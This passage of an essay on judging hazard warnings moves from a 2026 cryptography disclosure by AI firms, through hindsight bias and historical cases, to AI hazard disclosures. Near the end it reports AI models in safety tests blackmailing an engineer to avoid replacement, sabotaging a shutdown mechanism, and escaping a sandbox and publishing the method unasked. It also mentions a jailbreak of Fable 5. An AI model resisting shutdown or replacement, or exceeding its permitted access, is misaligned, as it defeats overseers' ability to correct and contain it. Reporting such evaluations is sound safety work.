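People tried to deduce what had been withheld. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, suggested within the day that either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to solve the problems behind today's encryption, or the NSA was simply worried about lattices (The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026)). Attackers could make the same deductions just as easily, so withholding the algorithm's name probably gave less protection than withholding the method.

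#### Thursday 3 December

The British wording was better. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, that it concerned algorithms in current use, and that it was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's lattice papers. His briefing cleared up what the Americans had left open for a day. He would not name the algorithms, and said that Britain had learned of the discovery through classified channels and that questions about the secrecy were for the NSA.

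Whitehouse also addressed the general public, which neither American statement had really done. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes Whitehouse's advice that people in general "should not worry about their bank account security". Anyone using reputable services and devices with automatic updates would get the stronger encryption without doing anything. In a written release, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that organisations with valuable data or critical systems should complete their highest priorities by 1 January 2031, and that most other users should take "a measured approach".

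This has two weaknesses. The release called for "urgent action" but left the deadlines unchanged, so a manager could reasonably wonder what had become more urgent. Whitehouse answered that some organisations had been treating the deadlines as optional and could no longer do so. The remark about bank accounts is also a strong reassurance, and nobody outside the classified channels can check it. It may well be right, but if a criminal gang does break into accounts this way, people will remember that remark above the rest.

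NIST (2026) published its own statement the same day. It remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's results, and urged organisations to switch to them faster, starting with their most critical systems. But NIST opened the statement by mentioning "recent reports from Anthropic and the NSA" without explaining that the reports were about different things.

#### Saturday 5 December

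Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI finally cleared this up in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The government had been referring to these discoveries, which were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them promptly and consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

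Together, the four main messages look like this:

| Who | Date | How they described the danger | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three US agencies | 2 December | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" | Government and industry to upgrade together |
| NSA alone | 2 December | "A significant threat" | Operators of sensitive government networks to move faster at once |
| NCSC | 3 December | "No immediate threat" | Organisations with valuable data to meet existing deadlines, others to take a measured approach |
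| Anthropic and OpenAI | 5 December | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | Everyone to take the NSA's steps |

The companies wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed". This is true of any mathematical fact, and it corrects the impression that AI had damaged something. But it offers little comfort, because a weakness is harmless while nobody knows about it, and these have now been found. The companies' actions were more informative, since they had moved the change to their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Precautions taken by those who know the secret are useful evidence of how seriously to take a warning, and these suggest more urgency than the phrase "not an immediate threat" does. However, an AI company is an unusually attractive target, so its timetable may not suit a business such as a dental practice.

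The New York Times had reported that the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The NSA did not immediately respond when AFP asked about this, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies did not mention the request, but argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP took this as a sign that their tests were continuing. The companies also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

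*OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*, a report by the Czech broadcaster ČT24, relays a comment from the news site Axios that governments and the industry now have to warn the public without causing panic or helping attackers. The companies did not explain which of these two concerns kept the algorithm's name out of the statement. Fear of helping attackers is the more likely reason and a much better one, and the companies could have stated it briefly.

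#### Bitcoin and Anthropic's shares

The clearest market movements were upwards. Anthropic's share price rose by 15% while people were claiming that it had broken RSA. Investors seem to have thought this ability made the company more valuable, though other news may have contributed. Nothing suggests that Anthropic let the rumour spread for this reason. But because an alarming story can raise the value of the company it is about, the share price alone can't prove whether the story caused panic or other harm.

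Bitcoin uses digital signatures to prove that an owner has authorised a payment. The companies did not name the kind of mathematics behind these signatures or say that it was safe. After their statement on Saturday, bitcoin's price rose roughly 3%, from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Traders may have been relieved to read "no immediate threat" and then noticed that the statement gave no assurance about signatures. The movement may also have had nothing to do with the statement, since bitcoin often moves by 3% in a day. Either way, holders who sold because nobody would say whether bitcoin's signatures were safe had a sensible reason for doubt.

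#### The message in three sentences

The agencies could have told the public nearly everything it needed without any technical detail. This version uses only facts that were public by 5 December:

> AI companies have found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet today, but not in the new post-quantum standards. We are not yet saying which kinds of encryption are affected, and we see no immediate threat to the public. Adversaries are already copying encrypted data to read later, so organisations whose information must stay secret for years should move to the new standards now, starting with their most sensitive systems. Everyone else should leave automatic updates on.

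The second sentence is the most important, because it explains why there is something to do now if there is no immediate threat. The first would have stopped engineers from distrusting the replacements. The third admits the secrecy, as Prince did, and gives ordinary people something easy to do. An attacker would learn no more from this warning than from the statements the agencies and companies actually published.

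The warning still lacks a date for the next update, because no agency has announced one. Officials may not know when they can safely name the algorithms, but they could promise to report in March, for example, on how many critical systems have switched away from them. That report would also show whether anyone had acted on the warning.

#### What outsiders cannot yet judge

The most important missing fact is how much the discoveries shorten *z*, the time until someone can break today's encryption. If they shorten it by thirty years, the NSA's language was restrained, and the British deadline of 2031 may be too late to protect some secrets. If they save an attacker only a small fraction of an impossibly long computation, "significant threat" was too strong. Everything the agencies and companies have published is consistent with either possibility.

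Because the companies are keeping the dates of discovery secret, outsiders also cannot tell how long officials waited, or whether the warning of 2 December was ready earlier or the rumours hastened it. "Promptly" could mean a day or a month. One security executive told Infosecurity Magazine that he thought the RSA rumour had prompted the NSA to act, but that is a guess, and the agency may have been preparing the advisory for weeks.

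It is also too soon to know how people responded. Press reports from that week describe worried boards and urgent posts by investors, but give no figures for how many hospitals, banks or water companies had begun to replace their encryption. That will take months to measure, and the results will be hard to interpret because many organisations were already switching before the warning. Cloudflare reported that post-quantum encryption protected 73% of the human web traffic reaching its network on 1 December, the day before the warning.

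## Judging the decision afterwards

Suppose the safety agency warns the owners of the carbon monoxide detector, and 900,000 households spend $18 million on spares. Ten weeks later the manufacturer repairs the flaw, and nobody has reported an attack. A newspaper calls the warning an expensive false alarm. The newspaper may be right, or the warning may have deterred attackers by putting a second detector in so many homes.

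To tell these apart, the newspaper would need to know what would have happened if the agency had stayed silent (the *counterfactual*). Nobody can observe that, so people tend to judge a decision by what did happen. This confuses luck with judgement, like calling a drunk driver careful because he got home safely.

### What a warning is worth on average

One way to separate the two is to estimate the decision's value from what was known when it was made. Suppose a hazard has a 10% chance of being real. Without a warning, a real hazard would do 1,000 units of harm, which could be injuries or millions of dollars. A public warning would prevent 60% of that harm, but it would also cause over-reaction that does 20 units of harm whether or not the hazard is real.

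| | Hazard real (10%) | Hazard not real (90%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Warn the public | 400 + 20 = 420 | 20 | 60 |

The warning prevents 600 units of harm one time in ten, or 60 on average. It costs 20, so it leaves the public 40 units better off. If *p* is the probability that the hazard is real, a warning pays whenever

600*p* > 20

which means whenever *p* is above about 3.3%. This break-even figure is often more useful than the average. An official who can't say whether the probability is 8% or 15% doesn't need to know, because a warning pays in both cases.

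Yet nine in ten such warnings will look like false alarms. An official who gives five of them has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of never seeing one of the hazards turn out to be real. A colleague who says nothing in the same five cases will probably gain a reputation for good sense. Even when the hazard is real, 400 units of harm still occur after a warning, and people may blame the official for not warning them more forcefully.

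False alarms may also make people ignore later warnings, as the research on tornadoes suggests. In this example, only a great loss of credibility would change the answer. If a warning prevented 50% of the harm instead of 60%, the break-even probability would rise to 4%. The warning would stop being worthwhile only if it prevented less than 20%.

Misuse risk changes the answer much more easily. Suppose publication would also help attackers and so add 50 units of harm on average. The warning would then cause 70 units of harm to prevent 60, and the public would be better off without it. A private warning to the people who can repair the weakness may still do more good than harm. If they could prevent 40% of the harm from the weakness, and the risk of a leak added 5 units of harm on average, the net benefit would be 35 units, with no public over-reaction to subtract. Publishing the warning without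 the method might also work. If that cut the misuse harm from 50 units to 10, the net benefit would be 30, and the people at risk would know about the danger.

Stronger evidence that a hazard is real may add little to the case for publishing it. Attackers can't exploit a weakness that doesn't exist, so an average of 50 units of harm from misuse could mean 500 units if the hazard is real and none if it isn't. A public warning about a real hazard would then prevent 600 units of harm and cause 500. The difference is only 100 units, so the break-even probability rises to 20%. If misuse would cause more than 600 units of harm, publication wouldn't be justified even if the hazard were certain.

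Real officials rarely have such exact numbers, and the calculation ignores who suffers each harm, which mattered a good deal in the pill warning of 1995. But it does show that a critic of the warning can't just point out that nothing happened. The critic has to argue that the evidence at the time put the probability below 3.3%, or that the official should have expected a much worse reaction.

### How knowing the outcome changes the judgement

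Hindsight bias makes it difficult for critics to judge the decision afterwards. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 article, reports three experiments on Israeli students. In the first, students read 150-word descriptions of events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of each of four possible results. One group was not told the result. Each of the other groups read a final sentence giving one of the four results as what really happened, so most of these students had false information.

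English speakers who were not given a result put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average and a Gurkha victory at 21.3%. Students who thought the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57.2%, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38.4%. Across six versions of the experiment, learning of a result raised its apparent probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

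The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Hebrew-speaking students rated the relevance of one detail in the story, that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses, on a seven-point scale. They gave it 5.78 if they had read of a British victory and 4.11 if they had read of a Gurkha one. Investigators face the same problem after a disaster. The one memo that mentioned the danger will look much more prominent to them than it did on the day it arrived with forty others.

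In the second experiment, 80 students learned a result and then tried to answer as if they hadn't. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In the third, 94 students guessed how people who did not know the result had answered, and the students who knew it guessed 8.7 points too high. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the 10.8 points in the first experiment, so telling a jury to ignore the outcome probably does little good.

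Fischhoff also found the strongest effect for results that had seemed unlikely. On average, learning that something had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. Suppose the invented hazard had a 2% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 49. Silence would have been narrowly right, because 2% is below the break-even figure. If the hazard turned out to be real, doubling the odds to 2 to 49 would make the chance look like 3.9%, and people would conclude that the official should have spoken.

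Fischhoff concedes that some of this shift may be legitimate, because a result can teach people about the world. Someone who sees the Gurkhas win should perhaps rate them more highly in the next war. That is a reason to change the next forecast, but the last forecaster did not have the same information.

The original experiments were small, with about 20 students in each group, and attempts to repeat them have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. Stronger evidence comes from Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues, who pooled 95 studies of hindsight bias in 2004 and found a modest effect. The bias is probably real, but the 10.8-point figure is not a reliable guide to its size in other settings.

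People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, if they believed an event had happened, they remembered rating it as more likely than they had. An official who relies on memory to explain an old decision may therefore give a false account without meaning to.

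### The year-2000 repairs

When a warning succeeds, the harm never happens, so the best evidence that the warning was justified never appears. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the year 2000 computer problem. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so in January 2000 they might treat the new year as 1900. A pension system could then calculate that someone born in 1935 was minus 35 years old. During the 1990s programmers warned that banks, hospitals and power stations could fail. Governments and companies paid for repairs, and common estimates of the worldwide total start at around $300 billion. Very little went wrong when the year changed, and many people concluded that the experts had made the problem up.

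The faults the experts reported were real. When programmers set the clocks forward on test systems, some of the systems failed. Some faults also went unfixed. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of carrying a baby with Down's syndrome.

It is harder to say whether the repairs were worth the money. Sceptics point out that Italy, South Korea and Russia started later and spent much less than the United States or Britain, but did not suffer noticeably more. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that many organisations, especially small ones, could have waited and fixed whatever broke. This is a much better argument than "nothing happened", because it is based on how people who ignored the warning got on. But those countries often depended less on old mainframes. They also ran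 a lot of software that American companies had already repaired, so they got part of the benefit without paying for it.

Both sides may be right about different repairs, so a single judgment on the whole $300 billion would be wrong about some of them. A bank whose payment system failed in a test had an excellent reason to fix it. A small office that replaced every computer, when the worst it faced was retyping some invoices, probably overreacted.

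The dispute would be easier to settle if more organisations had kept and published their failed tests, since what happened in 2000 doesn't change the meaning of a test result from 1998. The detector's manufacturer could keep and publish its own failed tests, and also record attempts to connect to its devices. The agency could ask households to report any case where the new detector sounded while the old one stayed green. If the warning letters took a fortnight to go out, researchers could compare streets that received them early with streets that received them late, without anyone having to delay a letter for the study.

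### British beef

In November 1986 British government vets identified a new and fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), which newspapers called mad cow disease. A scientific working party under Sir Richard Southwood reported in February 1989 that people were most unlikely to catch it, but that the implications would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong. Because the possible harm was so great, precautions could be worth taking even though they would probably turn out to be unnecessary. Ministers took some, including a ban in November 1989 on using cattle brain, spinal cord and certain other organs in human food.

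In public, however, ministers and officials mostly repeated the reassuring half of Southwood's conclusion. In May 1990 vets confirmed a similar disease in a pet cat, which suggested the cattle disease could spread to other species through food. Within days the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his small daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*, the government wanted to prevent consumer panic and protect beef exports.

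On 20 March 1996 the government announced that ten unusually young patients had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain illness, and had most likely caught it from BSE. A week later the European Commission banned exports of British beef. By the time the official BSE Inquiry reported in October 2000, 77 people had died, and the British death toll eventually reached 178.

The inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, had instructions to consider what was known at the time. It found that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials honestly believed that the risk to people was remote. But it also wrote that it was "now clear" that their campaign of reassurance was a mistake, which suggests that it was judging with hindsight.

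The inquiry also had a reason to criticise the reassurances that did not depend on the deaths. When officials reassured the public, they also reassured the slaughterhouse workers who had to cut out the spinal cord and the inspectors who had to check. After hearing for years that all beef was safe, these people had little reason to take trouble over a messy precaution. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that had passed as fit to eat. Officials could have foreseen this in 1990, and it would have been a failure even if nobody had ever fallen ill. So although the deaths led to the inquiry, it mainly judged the decision itself.

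It is much less certain how many lives candour would have saved. Most of the victims had probably eaten infected meat before the ban of November 1989, so a frank statement in 1990 would have come too late for them. Earlier secrecy may have done more damage. In the first half of 1987, officials restricted what government vets could tell outside colleagues about the new disease, and the inquiry found that this slowed the effort to understand it.

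### The radiation forecasts at Fukushima

Japan's SPEEDI computer system forecast where the wind would carry radioactive material from a damaged nuclear plant. After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant, the system lost its data link to the reactors, so its operators couldn't estimate how much radiation anyone would receive. Instead, they assumed a tiny release of one becquerel an hour and made hourly maps of where it would go. The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations found that these maps reached the relevant organisations, and that none used them to plan the evacuation or thought of publishing them.

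The maps mattered most on 15 March. At nine that morning an instrument near the main gate measured 11,930 microsieverts an hour, enough to give someone the normal annual limit for the public in about five minutes. At eleven the government told people 20 to 30 kilometres away to stay indoors, but many left. Namie's mayor had already decided to evacuate the town, and the city of Minamisoma helped residents who wanted to go. From about one o'clock the hourly maps showed radioactive material spreading west and then north-west. The committee concluded that people who left these two places from about three o'clock onwards had probably travelled in the same direction as the material.

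#### Two kinds of forecast

The evidence that officials feared panic concerns a different forecast. On 15 March, science ministry staff showed their minister a forecast of what would happen if the reactors released everything at once, which had not happened. It showed highly radioactive clouds over a region that the earthquake had already devastated. The committee's interim report quoted someone at the meeting as worrying that publication could cause "unnecessary confusion". The final report withdrew this because other people who had been there denied it and the committee could no longer establish who was right.

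The Japan Times' *Ministry hid data on fallout from public* (2012) described an internal document dated 19 March. According to the document, the minister and senior officials had decided at that stage that the forecast "could by no means be released to the public". The committee, however, found that they had made no concrete decision on 15 March. The evidence from April is clearer. Officials then planned to withhold any forecast based on assumed releases because they thought it would confuse people. Yukio Edano, the chief cabinet secretary, overruled them on 25 April and ordered them to publish everything.

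Fear of confusion helps to explain why officials withheld the worst-case forecast, which would have been little use to a family choosing which road to take. It doesn't explain why they withheld the hourly maps during the days when the maps could have helped. The organisations that had the maps wrongly thought they were useless without real doses, and they would have made this mistake about evidence even if they had expected the public to stay calm.

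#### How the investigators judged it

In *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, the committee concluded that the hourly maps could have helped local governments and residents choose a better time or direction for evacuation. This judgement is mostly fair, because the maps existed at the time and an official guideline already described how to use the system without data from the reactors. *Science ministry admits failings in handling of SPEEDI data*, in the Japan Disasters Digital Archive, reports that the ministry accepted part of the blame in July 2012, saying that it should have considered briefing the rest of the government but had acted in line with the basic disaster plan. A newspaper editorial, *SPEEDI report deepens suspicions* (2012), condemned this as self-justification. The ministry's defence looks weak given the guideline.

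However, one of the committee's own examples relies on hindsight. It suggests that people could have sheltered until about seven on the morning of 16 March, when the forecast wind no longer crossed any escape route. But each of the hourly maps the committee reprinted covers only the hour after it was made. Without asking for a longer forecast, an official on the afternoon of the 15th could not have known when the wind would turn. Nor could anyone have promised that conditions at the plant would not get much worse overnight. It would have been reasonable to expect a more modest step, such as a broadcast at three o'clock telling people not to drive north-west.

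It is also hard to show that the missing maps damaged anyone's health. In late March officials tested the thyroid glands of children in three municipalities, including two that lay in the direction of the forecasts and evacuation routes, and found none above the screening level. In the *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011), the committee accepted that the government might have drawn the same evacuation zones even if it had used the system.

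Evacuation was dangerous too. The International House of Japan (2026) counts 2,301 deaths related to the earthquake and the evacuation in Fukushima Prefecture by March 2020, and 160,000 people displaced at the peak. These figures don't separate the effects of the evacuation from those of the earthquake. But if a warning had sent more people onto the roads, some of them might have died, and any estimate of what the warning would have achieved has to count those deaths. In 2014 Japan's new nuclear regulator decided not to base evacuations on such forecasts, because nobody can reliably predict when a damaged reactor will release radiation.

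The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), a separate body appointed by the Japanese parliament, looked further back. It called the accident manmade and concluded that the people responsible could and should have foreseen it. People often say that after a disaster, and Fischhoff's results are a good reason to distrust it. But the commission also had evidence from before the accident. The plant's owner and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its power. Such evidence is much better than later recollection, although an investigator who knows about the tsunami will still notice warnings about tsunamis more readily than warnings about fires or aircraft.

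### The L'Aquila trials

By early 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months. A local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was predicting larger ones from measurements of radon gas, a method that seismologists did not trust, and some residents were frightened. The civil protection department called a meeting of experts in the city for 31 March. In a phone call that investigators later made public, the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, described the meeting as a media operation to calm people down.

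That day, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that scientists considered the situation favourable because the tremors were continuously releasing energy. He also agreed with the interviewer that people could relax over a glass of wine. The reassurance was false, since small tremors do not make a large one less likely. On 6 April an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people.

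In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, treats the verdict as an example of hindsight bias, in which the court punished people for failing to warn of an earthquake that nobody could have foreseen. Many scientists said the same at the time.

The trial judge, Marco Billi, gave a different reason. He accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, and convicted the seven for analysing the risk superficially and reassuring the public, which he linked to 29 of the deaths. Relatives and friends had testified that these victims used to go outside after a tremor, as local families had done for generations, but stayed in bed that night because of what officials had said. Billi was therefore trying to judge the decision. Hindsight may still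 have affected him, because an hour's discussion among experts will look more superficial after 309 people have died.

In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld this a year later. The appeal judges judged the experts by the science of the time and held De Bernardinis responsible for what he had told the public. That seems the right distinction. His statement about energy was already wrong on 31 March, a week before the earthquake, although nobody would have prosecuted him for it if the earthquake hadn't come.

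In a 2010 cost-benefit analysis, the seismologists Thomas van Stiphout, Stefan Wiemer and Warner Marzocchi found that the chance of a large earthquake had been too low to justify evacuating the whole city. But a night in the car is only a small burden on a family, so it can be worthwhile at a far lower probability than an evacuation. People were already taking this precaution, and De Bernardinis's reassurance led them to give it up. An official could honestly have said that a large earthquake remained unlikely, that nobody could rule one out, and that people in old stone houses who preferred to sleep outside were not being foolish.

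### The rumour in Wuhan

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, told former classmates in a group chat that seven people linked to a local food market had SARS. He had seen a laboratory report that named a SARS coronavirus. He soon added that the exact type of coronavirus was not yet clear. He asked the group to warn their families and not to spread the message further, but somebody posted it publicly.

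On 1 January the Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours. Two days later Li had to sign a reprimand at a police station accusing him of making untrue statements that had seriously disturbed public order. The police were worried about public alarm, and they were strictly right about the facts, since the disease turned out to be covid and not SARS.

China's Supreme People's Court published a commentary about the rumours on social media on 28 January, five days after the government had locked Wuhan down. The court argued that it might have been fortunate if the public had believed the rumour and, for fear of SARS, had worn masks, disinfected things and avoided wild animal markets. It also said the authorities should tolerate broadly true statements made without malicious intent. Li died of covid on 7 February. On 19 March national investigators found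 the reprimand improper, and the Wuhan police withdrew it and apologised to his family.

The commentary was not a court judgment and had no binding force. Its remark about masks depends on the outcome, because masks would have been a waste of effort if the outbreak had ended with seven patients. The police could have applied its test of broad truth and absence of malice on 3 January, before the outcome was known, by ringing the hospital and asking to see the laboratory report. Li's concern was justified that day and would have stayed justified if every patient had recovered. But if they had all recovered, the court would probably never have written about it, and the reprimand would still be on his file.

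Nobody knows how much difference it would have made not to reprimand Li. Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in 2020 that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had started its controls one week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had started three weeks earlier. Those figures estimate the effect of government controls, which Li's message to his classmates could not have imposed. The reprimand may have done more harm by discouraging other doctors from speaking, but that effect is the hardest to measure.

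### What to write down at the time

The Fukushima committee interviewed hundreds of people and still could not establish whether anyone at a meeting of senior officials had worried about confusing the public. A page of notes might have settled it. An official who has to decide about the detector could write such a page in half an hour, date it, and give a copy to someone outside the agency so that nobody can improve it later. It should record:

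- the evidence available that day, including any evidence against the hazard and any obvious test that nobody has run
- the probability that the hazard is real, as a range if necessary, and the probability at which a warning would stop being worthwhile
- what harmful things people might do if they heard the warning, and roughly how many people would do them
- the misuse risk, kept apart from the risk of alarm, and who else could already exploit the hazard
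- the alternatives, such as telling fewer people or leaving out the method, and the reason for rejecting each one
- objections from colleagues, in their own words
- what evidence would later show that the decision was wrong, who will collect it, and the date on which they will look at it

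## What followed disclosures of AI hazards, 2019 to 2026

AI companies rarely publish the notes they made when they decided to disclose a hazard, so outsiders mostly have to judge those decisions by announcements, press reports and later research. The questions worth asking about each case are who learned what, how long they waited to learn it, what protective action and over-reaction followed, and what outsiders still do not know.

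### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening sentence with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. In the announcement, OpenAI said it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it was releasing only a version less than a tenth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

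Journalists wrote headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. Several researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating to get attention, and the computer scientist Zachary Lipton titled a blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". Critics also complained that they could not check OpenAI's claim without access to the model.

Holding the model back protected people for about six months at most. In August, two computer scientists who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University published their own copy of the full model, built with roughly $50,000 of computing. This fits Bostrom's concept of an idea hazard, because OpenAI had shown that such a model was possible and its refusal to share it gave people a reason to build another.

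In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That alone doesn't show the fear was mistaken, because the delay may have prevented some misuse. But by then anyone had been able to download the Brown copy for more than two months, so perhaps few people wanted it for fake news. Readers in a Cornell survey also rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 they gave text from a version half its size.

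OpenAI was right about the kind of misuse but several years early. In May 2024 it reported that operators in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its much stronger later models in covert influence campaigns, most of which reached few people. The 2019 delay made researchers wait nine months for the full GPT-2 model, a minor inconvenience for a precaution. People who remember GPT-2 as hype may also discount later warnings, which would be a more lasting harm, though nobody seems to have measured this.

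### The blackmail test of 2025

Anthropic published a 120-page safety report when it launched its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. In one test, the model worked at a fictional company and could read the company's email. It learned that an engineer, also fictional, planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it frequently threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead. The testers had designed the scenario to force a choice between blackmail and accepting replacement.

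Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, quotes headlines saying that the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". Goldman writes that people on social media were angrier about another test, in which the model reported its users to the authorities for unethical conduct. Some said the results made them distrust both the model and Anthropic.

The headlines left out how often a model would resort to blackmail in an ordinary office. A high rate in a scenario built to provoke blackmail is little guide to that, just as a doubled risk of blood clots means little without the original risk. The headlines also made the problem look specific to Anthropic. A month later the company published a similar test of sixteen models from several developers, and some of its competitors' models resorted to blackmail in about 80% of runs or more. Because Anthropic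 had been the first to report the behaviour, readers could easily have concluded that its model was the worst.

Goldman worried that the backlash would teach other companies to say less, and pointed out that OpenAI had released one model without a safety report and that Google had published a thin one weeks late. Both happened before Anthropic's report, so the backlash cannot explain them. Companies that said less could also still have their models' hazards disclosed by outside groups. Within days, Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down.

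Anthropic took the main protective action before publication by launching the model with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier ones. It is unknown whether customers left because of the headlines.

### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it shared with selected organisations through Project Glasswing, and said it would not release the model to the public. In late March, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, security researchers had found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files, including a draft announcement of the model, open to anyone on the internet. Anthropic had to confirm that the model existed, and it brought the official announcement forward.

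The company said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that over 99% of them were still unfixed. It described a few that programmers had fixed and kept all the others secret.

Anthropic had briefed American security officials before the announcement, and on the day itself Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called in the heads of the big Wall Street banks. British financial regulators held urgent talks with the NCSC and planned to brief banks, insurers and exchanges within a fortnight. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that German banks also consulted the authorities. It is hard to call any of this an over-reaction, because a meeting is a tiny burden on a bank compared with a successful attack.

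White writes in *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks* that Anthropic agreed to slow the wider launch in response to the backlash, and that the European Commission welcomed this. But the company had limited the model to its partners from the first day, so the backlash did not cause that restriction.

Partners began searching their software for flaws, but until May their confidentiality terms restricted what they could share. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard later showed that finding flaws was much faster than fixing them.

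The safety report also described a test in which researchers told an early version of the model to try to escape an isolated computer environment. It succeeded, emailed the researcher in charge, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on public websites. Other developers could have read the report three months before OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July.

#### Whether Anthropic overstated the danger

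Accusations of hype also returned. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted an expert who suspected the announcement was "overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model. Critics accused the podcast host Rob Wiblin of alarmism over an explainer video. He replied in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on whether people had overstated the model's abilities.

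This time a government body, Britain's AI Security Institute, could check. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. The model was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Because the simulated company had no security staff fighting back and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, the testers could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

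Two reviews in June 2026 seem to contradict each other. On 4 June Chris Meserole, head of the industry body Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that the latest models' abilities followed a long trend and "should not have come as a surprise" (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). A week later Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

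Meserole and Epoch AI measured different skills. Meserole relied largely on a test of general programming. In early 2025, researchers had predicted that the best models would score 87% on it a year later. The leading models scored about 80%, and Mythos Preview then scored 93%. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests, most of which measure how well a model can *exploit* a known flaw.

The two reviews are closer on *finding* flaws. A group of 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. The new model gave the volunteers who maintain curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, one minor flaw and four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding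 flaws was unclear.

On exploitation, the remaining question, Epoch AI has the better evidence because it measured the skill directly. Some early sceptics had also looked at results for a weaker, unfinished version of the model, which was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The industry funds Meserole's forum, but it is not obvious which way that would bias him, because Anthropic benefits if people think its model is exceptional and the other five member companies benefit if they don't.

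An AI capability that improves at the expected rate can still reach a dangerous level. How far a model is ahead of the trend also matters, because it suggests how long defenders have before other models catch up. A seven-month lead from April would last until November, but at the low end of Epoch AI's range it would end in July. A hospital that spent the spring waiting for the argument about hype to end could have used up most of that time.

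### The June order

The next warning went to officials instead of the public and led to a far stronger reaction. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way to word requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards, known as a *jailbreak*, and told Anthropic.

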